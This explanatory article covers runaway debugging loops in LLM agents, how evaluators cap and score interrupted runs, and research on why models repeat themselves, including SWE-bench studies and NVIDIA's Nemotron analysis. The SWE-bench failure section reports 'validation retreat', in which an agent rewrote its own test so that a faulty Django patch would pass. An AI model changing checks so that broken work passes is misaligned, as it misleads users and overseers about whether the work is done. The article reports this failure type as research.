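# Runaway debugging loops in LLM agents and the use of round caps in evaluations

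## How tool-using agents work and how their runs end

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web. The model chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. Developers use agents to find and fix software bugs. AI companies, universities and government institutes also test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, to measure how much of the work a given model can do and what that costs.

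Some of these attempts never end on their own. An agent may rerun a failing test dozens of times, try variants of a repair that cannot work, or keep reading files without ever changing one. Evaluators cannot wait indefinitely, so they stop every attempt at some fixed limit. They then have to decide how to count an interrupted attempt, which might have been hopelessly stuck or one step from the solution. The decision affects both the success rates and the run lengths they publish.

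The *harness* (many papers say "scaffold") is the ordinary program around the model. It sends the model its messages, carries out the tool calls and determines when to stop. A *round*, which papers also call a turn or step, is one model response together with the tool results it triggers. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first message to the stop.

### A debugging run, round by round

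Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that computes invoice totals. In round 1, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output to the transcript, which shows one failure with an expected total of 107.50 and an actual total of 100.00. In round 2, the model calls a tool to read the file that computes the total. The mistake is visible in the code, which adds up the items but never adds the tax. In round 3, the model edits the file to add the tax.

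In round 4 the model reruns the test, which fails again, this time returning 850.00, because the program stores the tax rate as 7.5 and the new line is written for 0.075. The model reads this, divides the rate by 100 in round 5, and sees the test pass in round 6. In round 7 it writes a short summary and calls no tool, which ends the run.

Nothing in this cycle guarantees that the run will reach round 7. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. The *Custom Agents* page of Inspect's documentation shows the core of the cycle as a short loop that ends only when the model's reply contains no tool call. If the test had failed again in round 6, the model could have tried a third repair, or even a thirtieth, because the loop doesn't count attempts. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes the same gap in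 a similar example, where the model drops one fix for another with no limit on how many it may try. A passing test doesn't end the run either, since the model can go on to check or polish what already works.

Every agent is built around a loop, so repetition is not a defect in itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes the danger to loops that have no effective bound.

### The ways a run can end

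Designers intend a run to end when the agent declares itself finished. In the simplest harnesses, any reply without a tool call counts as that declaration. This is fragile because models sometimes write that they will call a tool and then fail to call it. Inspect's standard agent therefore has a submit tool. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the harness responds to a reply without tool calls by prompting the model to continue or submit. This prevents accidental stops, but a model that has nothing left to try and doesn't call submit is also prompted to carry on.

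Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, sent no such reminders and recorded exactly one reason why each run ended. They tested fifteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on everyday, office and technical tasks, for a total of 1,080 runs. The agent submitted its work in 823 of them. Another 165 ended on a reply that contained only text, but at least 63 of those replies were attempted tool calls in a format that the server software did not recognise, so an apparent decision to stop can be the result of a software fault. The harness ended 35 runs for repetition, 23 reached a cap on total output, and 11 reached the cap of 48 model requests. The remaining 23 ended on a truncated reply or a malformed tool call.

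An agent can also give up, ending the run while admitting that the work is incomplete. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sabotaging the environment of coding tasks, for instance by making the source folder read-only, so that agents could not progress without outside help. The agents were allowed to end a run by marking their work as unverified. On average, they had seen enough to recognise the obstacle after 7.5 steps, yet 34.0% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving up too early was rarer. When the agents also had a tool for calling in a human, they asked for help and submitted an empty repair in ten runs, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

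A run can also end for two reasons that have little to do with the agent's judgement. The first is that the transcript, which grows with every round, no longer fits in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. Inspect's standard agent stops by default when this happens. Evaluators who want longer runs can have the harness drop old messages or replace them with a summary, but this removes another natural end to the run. The second is a crash, which can happen when an outside service fails, the isolated computer on which the agent works stops working, or the harness runs out of memory. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of a loop at the level of whole runs, in which a few runs hang, the operator kills the process, and an automatic retry starts the same runs, which hang again.

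A run can also end at a *cap*, a fixed limit at which the harness stops it. A round cap limits the number of rounds, and other caps limit tokens, cost or time. A *capped run* is one that a cap stopped before the agent had finished. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes the typical log of such a run for graders. In the last message, the agent announces an action ("let me run..."), and the log ends before the action happens.

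How often runs end at the cap depends heavily on the model. *Mind2Act World* (2026) put three models in control of a simulated robot, with a cap of 150 decisions per run. In 450 runs per model under standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra reached the cap 15 times and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached it 160 times. Gemini-4-Argon never reached it and ended 409 of its runs itself. These counts don't measure success, because an agent can stop early and be wrong.

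### Exact loops, semantic loops and long work

In an *exact loop* the agent repeats the same tool call and gets the same result. In the invoice example it might look like this:

```
round 21   run the test    1 failed: got 850.00
round 22   run the test    1 failed: got 850.00
round 23   run the test    1 failed: got 850.00
```

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a repeat if the same tool call, ignoring differences in formatting, returned the same result at an earlier step. A repeated call with a new result does not count. In one of the paper's runs, an agent had to find servers on a grid and mark each as visited. It issued the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the search returned the same coordinates each time, and the second and third calls were repeats.

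Other definitions are stricter. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, has a detector for stuck runs that is on by default. It reports a run as stuck only after the same action and result occur at least four times, or after three repetitions if the action produces an error. A run can therefore count as looping under one definition but not another.

In a *semantic loop* the wording or the commands change, but the agent keeps returning to the same idea without progress:

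```
round 21   round the total to two places, run the test     1 failed: got 850.00
round 22   store the total as a decimal, run the test      1 failed: got 850.00
round 23   change how the total prints, run the test       1 failed: got 850.00
```

All three edits are different, but they rest on the same mistaken belief that the number has the wrong format. Comparing commands will not catch this, so *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines the fault by meaning. The fault occurs when one stretch of a run repeats the purpose, actions and outcomes of the preceding stretch of equal length, with no observable progress. In practice, another language model may judge whether this has happened.

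*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures the drift in agents that repeatedly revised an answer to a quiz question about plant names. Over four rounds, the draft grew from 16 words to 162, while the distance in meaning between consecutive drafts shrank from 0.144 to 0.007, so by the end the content was barely changing.

Real runs mix the two kinds. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test six times between steps 184 and 193 and repeatedly reversed itself in its written reasoning ("Wait, let me check...").

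Long but productive work can have the same outline:

```
round 21   correct the tax rate, run all tests          41 failed
round 22   correct the discount rule, run all tests     36 failed
round 23   correct the currency table, run all tests    29 failed
```

A harness that counts only rounds or tokens records the same thing in all three examples. Repeated commands don't reliably indicate a loop, since a productive agent also runs the same tests over and over. The edits distinguish the exact loop from the other two examples, but they make the semantic loop look productive. In the third example, the falling number of failures shows progress, but many tasks offer no such number. An agent may read files for twenty rounds with no visible progress before it makes the one edit that matters. Conversely, an agent waiting for a slow build may check its status five times and read "still running" each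 time, which is sensible even though it meets the formal definition of an exact loop. The software company JetBrains allows for such polling in its developer guide, *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, which advises checking a repeated call against some sign of progress before acting on it.

A run that contains a loop can still succeed. In the *DeLoop* experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained at least one exact repeat, compared with 12% of those without. A *runaway run* is one that would not end by itself within any practical limit. Runaway runs are even harder to identify than loops, because the cap stops a run before anyone can see whether it would have ended. If the cap stops a run at round 100, for example, the log can't show whether the agent would have fixed the bug in round 130.

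### Rounds, tokens, money and time

Inspect lets evaluators cap a run in several units, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* distinguishes them. A turn limit counts model responses, or rounds, while a message limit counts every message in the conversation, including tool results. With a limit of 30 messages, two of them the opening instructions, an agent that makes one tool call per round gets 14 rounds, and an agent that makes three calls per round gets 7. If the harness trims old messages to save space, the count may never reach the limit.

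Tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, measure the amount of text. Here the growth of the transcript matters, because the harness sends the whole of it again in every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. After *n* rounds the model has processed roughly

2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1)

tokens. A cap of 500,000 on all tokens, Inspect's default way of counting, stops this run in round 22. The same cap on output tokens alone would allow 1,000 rounds.

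A cost cap limits how much a run can spend on tokens, so the number of rounds it allows depends on the model's prices. At the prices in UK AISI's sample configuration, $2 buys 4 million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna but only 200,000 from Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same cap allows far more rounds with GPT-6 Luna.

Clock time depends on the hardware. Among the models Zhu and colleagues used, the slowest produced 6.9 tokens a second in a preliminary test, while one of the faster ones, on a different computer, produced 80 to 100. They based their time limits on the slowest model so that hardware would not determine the results. Even so, one computer slept for about forty minutes during a request because its lid was closed. That request took 3,228 seconds of clock time, close to the 3,710-second limit, although the server worked for only 811 seconds. Inspect has a separate limit on *working time*,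 which excludes waits for a busy server or for a person's approval. UK AISI recommends setting an ordinary time limit as well, because a run can last far longer than its working time.

Many evaluators set several caps and end a run when it reaches any one of them. Zhu and colleagues limited each run to 64 tool calls and 98,304 output tokens, in addition to their limit on requests. They had raised the output limits shortly before the main experiment, after the earlier limits cut off successful work in trial runs.

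### What an evaluator can do with a capped run

Inspect treats a run that hits a limit as an early exit, not an error. The scorer, which grades the result, then examines whatever exists at that point. According to UK AISI, such runs are "nearly always" scored as incorrect. If the task asks for an answer, an agent that never submitted one has left nothing to grade, but if the scorer inspects files, an unfinished run may already contain a working repair.

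An evaluator has three options:

- **Count it as a failure.** The run scores zero, whatever state it left behind, and stays in the total.
- **Score what it left.** The scorer grades the files or the answer as they stood at the stop, and the run stays in the total with that grade. Zhu and colleagues do this, as do Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, a test of office work in seven languages.
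- **Exclude it.** The run drops out of the reported statistics altogether, from the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

In a hypothetical set of ten runs, five agents submit a correct repair, three submit a wrong one, and the cap stops the other two. One of the two stopped agents has already written a repair that passes the tests. Counting both capped runs as failures gives a success rate of 5 out of 10, or 50%. Scoring the code they left behind gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. Excluding them gives 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. The agents did the same work in all three cases. The way capped runs are treated can also change the average run length.

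According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect by default excludes a run from the accuracy figure when scoring fails or when a grading model returns no readable verdict. Runs that crash also go unscored, unless the evaluator configures Inspect to grade their partial state. Evaluators who want to exclude capped runs have to add their own rule.

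## Bug-fixing agents on SWE-bench: quick successes and long failures

Much of the evidence on how coding agents get stuck comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks drawn from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives an *issue*, a report filed with the project, usually about a bug, and the project's code from that time. It must produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the scorer runs the project's tests on the result. OpenAI later released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked for clear descriptions and valid tests.

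### Three tools, one model, 500 issues

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, compared three tools on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands and Anthropic's Tools Claude are agents. Agentless is a pipeline that takes every issue through the same fixed stages and never revises a patch in response to test results. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the differences between them come from the software around the model. Liu and colleagues used logs and patches from SWE-bench's public archive rather than running the tools themselves. OpenHands ranked third on the benchmark at the time.

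The scores were close. OpenHands solved 265 of the 500 issues, Agentless 254 and Tools Claude 245.

The runs differed much more in length. Half of OpenHands's successful runs took 16 rounds or fewer, and 80% ended within 25, while 80% of its failed runs ended within 54. Tools Claude succeeded faster, with a median of 11 rounds and 80% of its successes within 19. Liu and colleagues conclude that returns diminish sharply after about 25 rounds, and that tools should be able to detect and stop futile attempts.

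Long runs can still succeed. If 80% of OpenHands's 265 successes came within 25 rounds, about 53 came later. Stopping every run at round 25 would have cut its score from 53% to roughly 42%, assuming that the agent worked the same way under the tighter cap. Of its 235 failures, about 47 were still running after round 54. A run that had reached round 25 without finishing had between an 18% and a 53% chance of success, depending on how many of the other failures had ended by round 25.

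### What the failed runs looked like

To find out what happened in the long runs, Liu and colleagues read the logs for 150 issues, drawn at random from the 329 on which at least one of the three tools had failed. Two annotators went through each case separately, named the types of failure they saw and marked the round at which the decisive mistake appeared. The work took about 620 hours. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.72 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recorded 342 failures, since one issue can involve several, and sorted them into 25 types.

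Three of these types describe an agent whose cycle of editing and testing has broken down:

- **Non-progressive iteration.** The agent edits the same piece of code again and again, and the patches differ only in trifles such as a renamed variable. This is a semantic loop in its plainest form.
- **Blind strategy switching.** After a failed attempt, the agent drops its approach for an unrelated one. No two attempts look alike, so the run doesn't resemble a loop, but nothing learned in one attempt carries over to the next.
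- **Validation retreat.** The agent changes the test until its faulty patch passes.

A run on Django, a framework for building websites, shows how validation retreat works. The agent's first patch for issue django-16454 failed the agent's own test script. The agent then rewrote the script instead of looking for the mistake in the patch, saying the new version would "better match real Django usage". The new script fit the faulty code and no longer checked what the issue required. A harness that monitored only for repeated commands or failing tests would have classified the run as making progress.

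Liu and colleagues list *context amnesia* as a separate category, in which the agent loses track of its goal or its own edits during a long run. For example, it may try to replace a line it has already changed, using the wording of the original file.

About half of each agent's failed issues (49.1% for OpenHands, 51.7% for Tools Claude) contained an error in the testing and revising stage. For OpenHands, the share of failures in this stage rose from 27% on issues that a person could fix in under fifteen minutes to 64% on those that would take an hour or more. These percentages overstate the role of loops because they also count agents that could not run the tests or misread their output. The annotators traced roughly 65% of cases to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the software environment. They link flawed reasoning to persistent loops and report that failed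 issues of this kind took on average 3.5 times more steps than successful ones.

### A supervisor for the stuck agent

Liu and colleagues concluded that a single agent lacks a way to correct its own strategy, so they added a second agent, the "Expert", to correct it. The Expert also runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its prompt describes every failure type in the taxonomy. The working agent, a version of OpenHands, must show the Expert its understanding of the issue and its planned fix before acting on them, and must ask for help when stuck. The Expert also reviews the history every 25 rounds and intervenes if it finds stagnation or a mistaken strategy. Runs were capped at 40 rounds, so each had room for only one such review.

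OpenHands originally failed on 108 of the 150 issues. With the Expert, it solved 24 of them (22.2%). Without an Expert but with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, it solved 7.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a plain second attempt would probably have solved some of the 108 too, and Liu and colleagues report no such rerun with the original model. Their other data allow a rough estimate. Tools Claude, an unsupervised agent with the same model, solved 40 of the 235 issues that OpenHands had failed (17%), and at that rate it would solve about 18 of the 108. The Expert did only moderately better than this, and the 7 issues solved with Claude 4 Sonnet seem a low baseline.

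It is also unclear how much of the gain came from breaking loops. Among the 24 rescued issues, the most common corrections in Liu and colleagues' count addressed misread test output (six cases), patches that hide a crash instead of fixing it (five) and errors in control flow (five). Their worked example, django-11239, involves no loop. The task was to pass encryption settings to the PostgreSQL database's command-line program. The working agent planned to send them as command-line arguments. Before it had implemented anything, the Expert supplied the missing fact that the program reads them from environment variables.

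### Do loops cause failure?

Evaluators noticed the link between loops and failure early. *AgentBench* (2023), one of the first broad tests of language models as agents, recorded why each run finished. Its "Task Limit Exceeded" category covered agents that reached the maximum number of turns without a solution or began to repeat themselves for many turns. *AgentBench* treated this outcome as often a sign of weak ability over many turns. The same pattern appears in the later office-work tests by Ranaldi and colleagues. Stronger models failed mostly by producing wrong output, while reaching the round cap was the most common type of failure for the smallest models and accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures.

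A loop may use up rounds in which the agent would otherwise have found the fix, in which case breaking the loop should raise the success rate. Or the agent may repeat itself because it doesn't know what else to do, in which case breaking the loop wouldn't help it find the fix.

Agentless has no revising stage, so it cannot fall into a debugging loop, yet it failed on 246 issues, compared with 235 for OpenHands. Its failures took a different form, and more than half included an error in locating the faulty code. The two tools differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it shows that a tool can avoid loops entirely and still fail about as often as OpenHands.

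In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, first released in 2024, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained open-weight Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a run as stuck if the agent took the same action three times in a row. This definition does not depend on the results of the actions, so it includes some runs that are not exact loops. The figures below show each model before and after training. SWE-bench Lite is a smaller, easier set of 300 tasks, and 7B, 14B and 32B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

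| Model and task set | Stuck runs | Average rounds | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Verified | 39.6% → 21.0% | 21.9 → 35.3 | 1.8% → 10.6% |
| 14B, Verified | 32.1% → 21.3% | 25.5 → 30.1 | 4.0% → 16.4% |
| 32B, Verified | 29.4% → 23.8% | 24.6 → 31.6 | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| 32B, Lite | 16.7% → 18.1% | 15.5 → 29.3 | 3.0% → 15.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, stuck runs became rarer after training and solved issues more common, but most of the 32B model's improvement must have come from something other than avoiding loops. Its share of stuck runs fell by 5.6 percentage points, while its share of solved issues rose by 13.6. Even if every run that escaped a loop had ended in a correct patch, this would account for less than half of the improvement. On SWE-bench Lite, the same model got stuck slightly more often after training and still solved five times as many issues.

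### Breaking the loops by force

A better test is to suppress the repetition and change nothing else. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *SWE-smith*. They trained another 32B model on 5,016 successful runs, most of them by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified with each run capped at 75 rounds and $2. More than a quarter of its runs contained a stretch of at least ten repetitive actions, compared with less than 4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs.

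A run with a repetitive stretch of length ten had an 89% chance of failure, and 53% of the model's failed runs ended at a limit, often before the agent had changed any of the project's code. When the agent chose to submit a patch, the patch was right 60% of the time, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63%. Overall, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more of the issues (58.2%). From these figures, the smaller model at first seems nearly as good, with loops causing most of the difference.

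Yang and colleagues then changed the harness in two steps. If the agent issued the same kind of command six times in a row, or viewed files four times in a row, the harness added a warning to the command's output with advice to try something different, in particular searching for the relevant code. If the agent continued for two more commands, the harness rejected its choices and requested a new action up to ten times, until the model produced one that used a different command. If the repetition still continued, the harness raised the randomness of the model's output or inserted messages written as if by the model.

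Repetition fell drastically, but the number of solved issues dropped slightly, to 192 of 500 (38.4%). Variations on the method gave similar results. Yang and colleagues suggest viewing repetitive actions as symptoms of the model's difficulty with a task rather than as a failure in their own right.

If the loops had been the only thing wrong with the runs that contained them, breaking them should have raised the total from 201 solved issues to about 250. This rough estimate assumes that 125 of the 500 runs contained a long repetitive stretch and that 11% of those succeeded, solving about 14 issues. The other 375 runs then solved 187, a success rate of 50%, and at that rate the 125 runs would have solved about 62. The actual total was 192. The small drop from 201 could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to have hidden a gain of fifty issues.

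The experiment is limited by its definition of repetition. Yang and colleagues compared only the names of commands, so an agent that opened ten different files in a row counted as repeating itself. File views made up 73% of the longest repetitive stretches. Some of these were probably ordinary reading, and interrupting them may have done enough harm to cancel out a benefit elsewhere. More importantly, an agent forced to use a new command may stay in a semantic loop. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the view that visible repetition makes these runs fail, but it leaves open whether agents would succeed more often if something changed their reasoning, as the Expert was meant to do.

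A runtime detector that stops a hopeless run saves money even if the loop is a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

### Why long runs fail more often

OpenHands's failures were much longer than its successes. This pattern would appear even if no round did any harm, so it also doesn't show that agents get worse as they go on.

A hypothetical agent attempts 100 bugs, of which it can fix 50. For each bug it can fix, it has a 10% chance of finding the solution in each round. The harness stops every run at round 50. About 80% of the successes then arrive by round 16, and every run on an impossible bug lasts exactly 50 rounds. A plot of these run lengths would show quick successes and long failures, much as the real logs do, even though the agent is as capable in round 49 as in round 1. The long runs are mostly on bugs the agent could never fix, because a run ends before the cap only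 if the agent succeeds.

Real tasks also differ in difficulty, though less neatly, and difficulty affects both how long a run lasts and whether it succeeds. The three tools that Liu and colleagues compared each solved only 13% to 20% of the issues that would take a person an hour or more. But longer runs don't always go with more failures. In every row of the table, Pan and colleagues' trained model took more rounds on average than the untrained one and solved more issues. Yang and colleagues' model also solved 31 issues after 40 or more rounds.

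The length of a run may still contribute to failure in itself. The agent has more history to keep track of as the run goes on, which could lead to context amnesia. A loop might also sustain itself, with each repetition in the transcript making the next more likely. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected relevant evidence in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They froze runs, some of them from SWE-bench, at a point where the history already contained repeated actions that the agent should have recognised and abandoned. They then gave this history to different models, asked each for the next action, and had another model judge whether the action took proper account of the history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to take proper account of it in 32.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 34.5% and Llama 3.1 70B in 59.1%.

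All the models read the same histories, so many of them failed to leave a loop that a different model had started. This fits the idea that loops sustain themselves. But Zhang and colleagues did not test versions of the same histories with the repetition removed, so the figures cannot show how much the repetition contributed to these failures. The judging model agreed with human annotators in only about 76% of a sample of cases.

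### Giving up early and going on too long

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones find SWE-bench Verified much easier. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 80.8% on it for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's own benchmark contains 60 past bugs in distributed systems, which are programs whose parts run as separate processes and exchange messages. Such bugs are hard to find by reading code because they often depend on the exact order of events. Yan and colleagues tested ten models with the same simple harness and capped each run at 450 rounds, $5 and 30 minutes.

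The models differed widely in how long they ran. The table shows results for four of them when given only a description of the symptoms. The lengths are for runs in which the agent submitted its work, and the last column totals the results on all 60 bugs.

| Model | Median rounds | Longest run | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | under 85 | 36 |
| GPT 5.4 | 29 | under 85 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 167 | 37 |
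| GLM 4.7 | 77 | over 190 | 20 |

Yan and colleagues report that the GPT models either produce a patch quickly or give up, while the Claude models and GLM 4.7 work on hard bugs for a long time. Neither pattern is clearly better. GPT 5.4 mini fixed almost as many bugs as Claude Opus 4.6 in much shorter runs, while GLM 4.7 worked longest and fixed the fewest. The tails may be longer than the table shows, because it leaves out runs that ended without a submission. GLM 4.7 had seven of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had a long tail, had nineteen. Yan and colleagues think that most of the ones Sonnet later recovered had run out of time.

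They also ran every bug a second time with extra debugging information, such as logs, stack traces or notes on suspicious code, which allows a comparison of long and short runs by the same model on the same bug. On the 31 hardest bugs, the extra information raised the average pass rate from 31.0% to 50.0% and cut the average run from 57.6 rounds to 43.1. Runs became shorter even when the outcome didn't change. Agents that passed both times used 11.4 fewer rounds on average the second time. Agents that failed both times used 9.0 fewer, so shortening the run was evidently not enough to make them pass. When a failure became a success, the run shrank by 28.7 rounds, which suggests that the agent had spent many of the original rounds searching for information it was now given.

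Two of the bugs show this. One, in a library called Raft, was a deadlock in which one part of the program waited forever for another part that had already stopped. Kimi K2.5 spent 225 rounds on it, made its first edit in round 174 and produced a workaround in the wrong file. When given a printout showing which operation was blocked, it made its first edit in round 9 and had a correct patch by round 36. The other bug, in ZooKeeper, corrupted access permissions after a crash. Gemma 4 gave up on it after four rounds without editing anything. When given a table of the permissions after the crash, it fixed the bug in twelve rounds. In both the 225-round failure and the four-round one, the agent lacked information that it could not easily get from the code.

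Extra information can also start a loop. In Kvrocks, a database that copies its data to other machines, a thread could block while sending updates to a slow copy. The main machine then kept its log of recent changes for too long, and its disk filled up. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the output of a failing test, which correctly showed that disk use had passed 512 megabytes. By coincidence, that is also Kvrocks's default limit on the log's size. The model had read the faulty code by round 15, but it came back to the 512-megabyte figure or the log limit in 52 of its 205 rounds. It worked out the real mechanism in round 128, but in round 158 it decided that the settings were to blame after all, and it was still adjusting them when its 30 minutes ran out. Without the test output, the same model had patched the right code in 49 rounds.

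## Nemotron 3.5: a model that keeps reopening settled conclusions

In the Kvrocks case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the real cause of the bug and then went back to blaming the settings. NVIDIA found a similar pattern in Super, the larger of the two open-weight models introduced in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026). The paper examines why some of Super's runs fail to end and counts how often the pattern occurred. These loops arise in the model's own reasoning, though faults in the surrounding program can also cause endless runs.

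NVIDIA describes the loop as "failed negative proof". The agent looks everywhere for something, finds nothing and concludes that it doesn't exist. It then reopens the question and looks again. A hypothetical agent that answers questions about a bank's fees might do this:

```
call 9     search "wire fee waiver"          no match    so there is no waiver
call 10    search "transfer fee exemption"   no match    so there is no waiver
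call 11    search "waived wire charges"      no match    so there is no waiver
```

This is a semantic loop, since the searches differ but the conclusion never changes. Each call looks normal on its own. According to NVIDIA, a looping agent makes more calls of ordinary length, so the average call length does not reveal the loop. The reasoning becomes extremely long or hits a limit only towards the end.

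### Before and after one training stage

The main figures come from tau3-banking, a test in which an agent looks up rules in a bank's documents to serve a customer played by another language model. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks eight times, for 776 runs. NVIDIA identified loops by reading the reasoning in finished runs. It also tracked two measures that don't require reading the runs: the share of runs in which at least one model call hit its output limit, and the amount of text per run. The table compares the model before and after a training stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

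| | Before MOPD | After MOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a runaway loop | 153 (19.7%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Runs that hit an output limit | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| Output tokens per run | 35,173 | 13,669 |

Most of the extra text probably came from the looping runs. If the other runs averaged about 13,700 tokens both before and after MOPD, the looping runs must have averaged roughly 123,000, which means that a fifth of the runs produced more than two thirds of all output. NVIDIA's other tests only partly support the assumption that the other runs stayed the same length. On the three tests where the earlier model almost never hit a limit, MOPD changed output length by at most 10%. But on a test of computer use, where the earlier model hit a limit in only 1.2% of runs, output fell by more than 60%.

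In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). For MOPD, NVIDIA first trained several specialist teachers, including one for work with tools and one for scientific and mathematical reasoning. The student then wrote its own responses, and the teacher for that subject rated every token. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

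Suppose the student has reached a conclusion and then writes "Wait", a word it gave a probability of 0.9. If the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of only 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and training makes the student less likely to write "Wait" at that point. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself, so training can correct passages where it has already begun to repeat the same reasoning.

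The comparison covers the whole stage, so it can't show which teacher did the most to end the loops. It may have been the conversation teacher, whose own training included practice in declining to answer and a small penalty on long reasoning. Even with the loops ended, the finished model solves only 18.9% of the banking tasks, and nearly all of its remaining failures must have other causes.

### Quantization and the decision to stop

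Quantization means storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. NVIDIA released Super in a 16-bit version and in one that stores most weights in 4 bits. Some of the weights are grouped into blocks called experts, and the model uses only some of these blocks for any given token. Before MOPD, the 16-bit model ran away in 19.7% of the banking runs. With the expert weights at 4 bits, the figure was 28.2%. With them at 8 bits, it was 17.9%, and the difference from the 16-bit model could easily be chance. The loop therefore existed without quantization, and storing the expert weights at 4 bits made it more common.

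Quantization apparently did not make the model less knowledgeable. On a test of factual questions, the quantized versions avoided false answers about as often as the original. NVIDIA suggests that the rounding errors instead disturb the choice between stopping and continuing. The model writes a special marker when it ends a stretch of reasoning. In normal runs, the marker's probability was about 0.99 where the model wrote it and practically zero everywhere else. In ten runaway runs from before MOPD, the marker's peak probability had a median of 0.043. After MOPD, the corresponding median was 0.729.

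A small change in this probability can have a large effect over a long run. A hypothetical model with ten natural stopping points and a 30% chance of stopping at each would continue past all ten about 2.8% of the time. With a 20% chance, it would do so about 10.7% of the time, nearly four times as often.

After MOPD, 4-bit expert weights did little harm, with three runaway loops compared with one at 16 bits. NVIDIA calls the link between rounding error and extra text coherent but not demonstrated to be causal. Two versions of the same model can get stuck in runaway loops at different rates, so an evaluation result for one may not hold for the other.

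### Why a model prefers the step that gets it nowhere

NVIDIA's analysis shows a model failing to stop, but it doesn't explain why models are so likely to repeat earlier reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, using reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They gave open-weight models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same stretch of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. The models had no tools, so these loops occurred within the text of their reasoning.

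The *temperature* setting determines how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely one. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

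They show with a short argument how such an error can produce a loop. Suppose a model can face *n* kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation there is also an easy step that leads nowhere, such as restating a known fact. The training examples take the easy step with probability *p* and the correct one with probability 1 − *p*. A model that cannot tell the situations apart has to spread its bets. The assignment that best fits the examples gives

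- the easy step a probability of *p*,
- each of the *n* correct steps a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy step has a probability of 0.30 and each correct step only 0.14. A model that always takes the most likely step will therefore never make progress, even though the examples made progress 70% of the time. Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*. In debugging, the easy step might be to run the test again, which is possible for any bug, whereas the right edit differs from one bug to the next.

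Real reasoning is too messy to test this cleanly, so the experiment uses an artificial task. Each map has a start point connected to a junction, and five separate paths lead away from the junction, one of them to the goal. The training examples are walks that at every point move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The only difficult step is at the junction, where the model has to work out which path leads to the goal, because everywhere else there is just one way forward. The labels on the map change every time.

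A model that had learned these walks perfectly would go straight to the goal at temperature zero. The small model that Pipis and colleagues trained often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When they shortened the paths, which makes the right choice easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared and the model almost always reached the goal.

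This fits the results on the contest problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. In one run, it had to sort letters into pairs and calculate a probability. It kept deriving the same fact about the pairs in different words and eventually repeated a single sentence until the end, so a semantic loop turned into a verbatim one. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made substantial progress.

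### Making the same mistake again

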